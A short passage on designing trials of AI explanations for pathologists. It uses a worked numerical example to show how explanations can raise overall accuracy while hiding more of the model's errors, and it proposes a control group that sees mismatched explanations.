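Comparing experts' accuracy with and without explanations would not be enough to measure this, since an explanation can simply make people trust the model more. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 slides. Without explanations, pathologists accept 80 of the 90 right answers and reject 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so they make 85 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 88 of the right answers and reject only 2 of the wrong ones, so they make 90 correct decisions even though they miss three more of the model's mistakes.

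A useful trial would therefore report results for the two kinds of slide separately and include a third group of pathologists who see explanations taken from other slides. If this group's decisions improved as much as those of pathologists who saw the matching explanations, the content of the explanations would not be the cause of the improvement.
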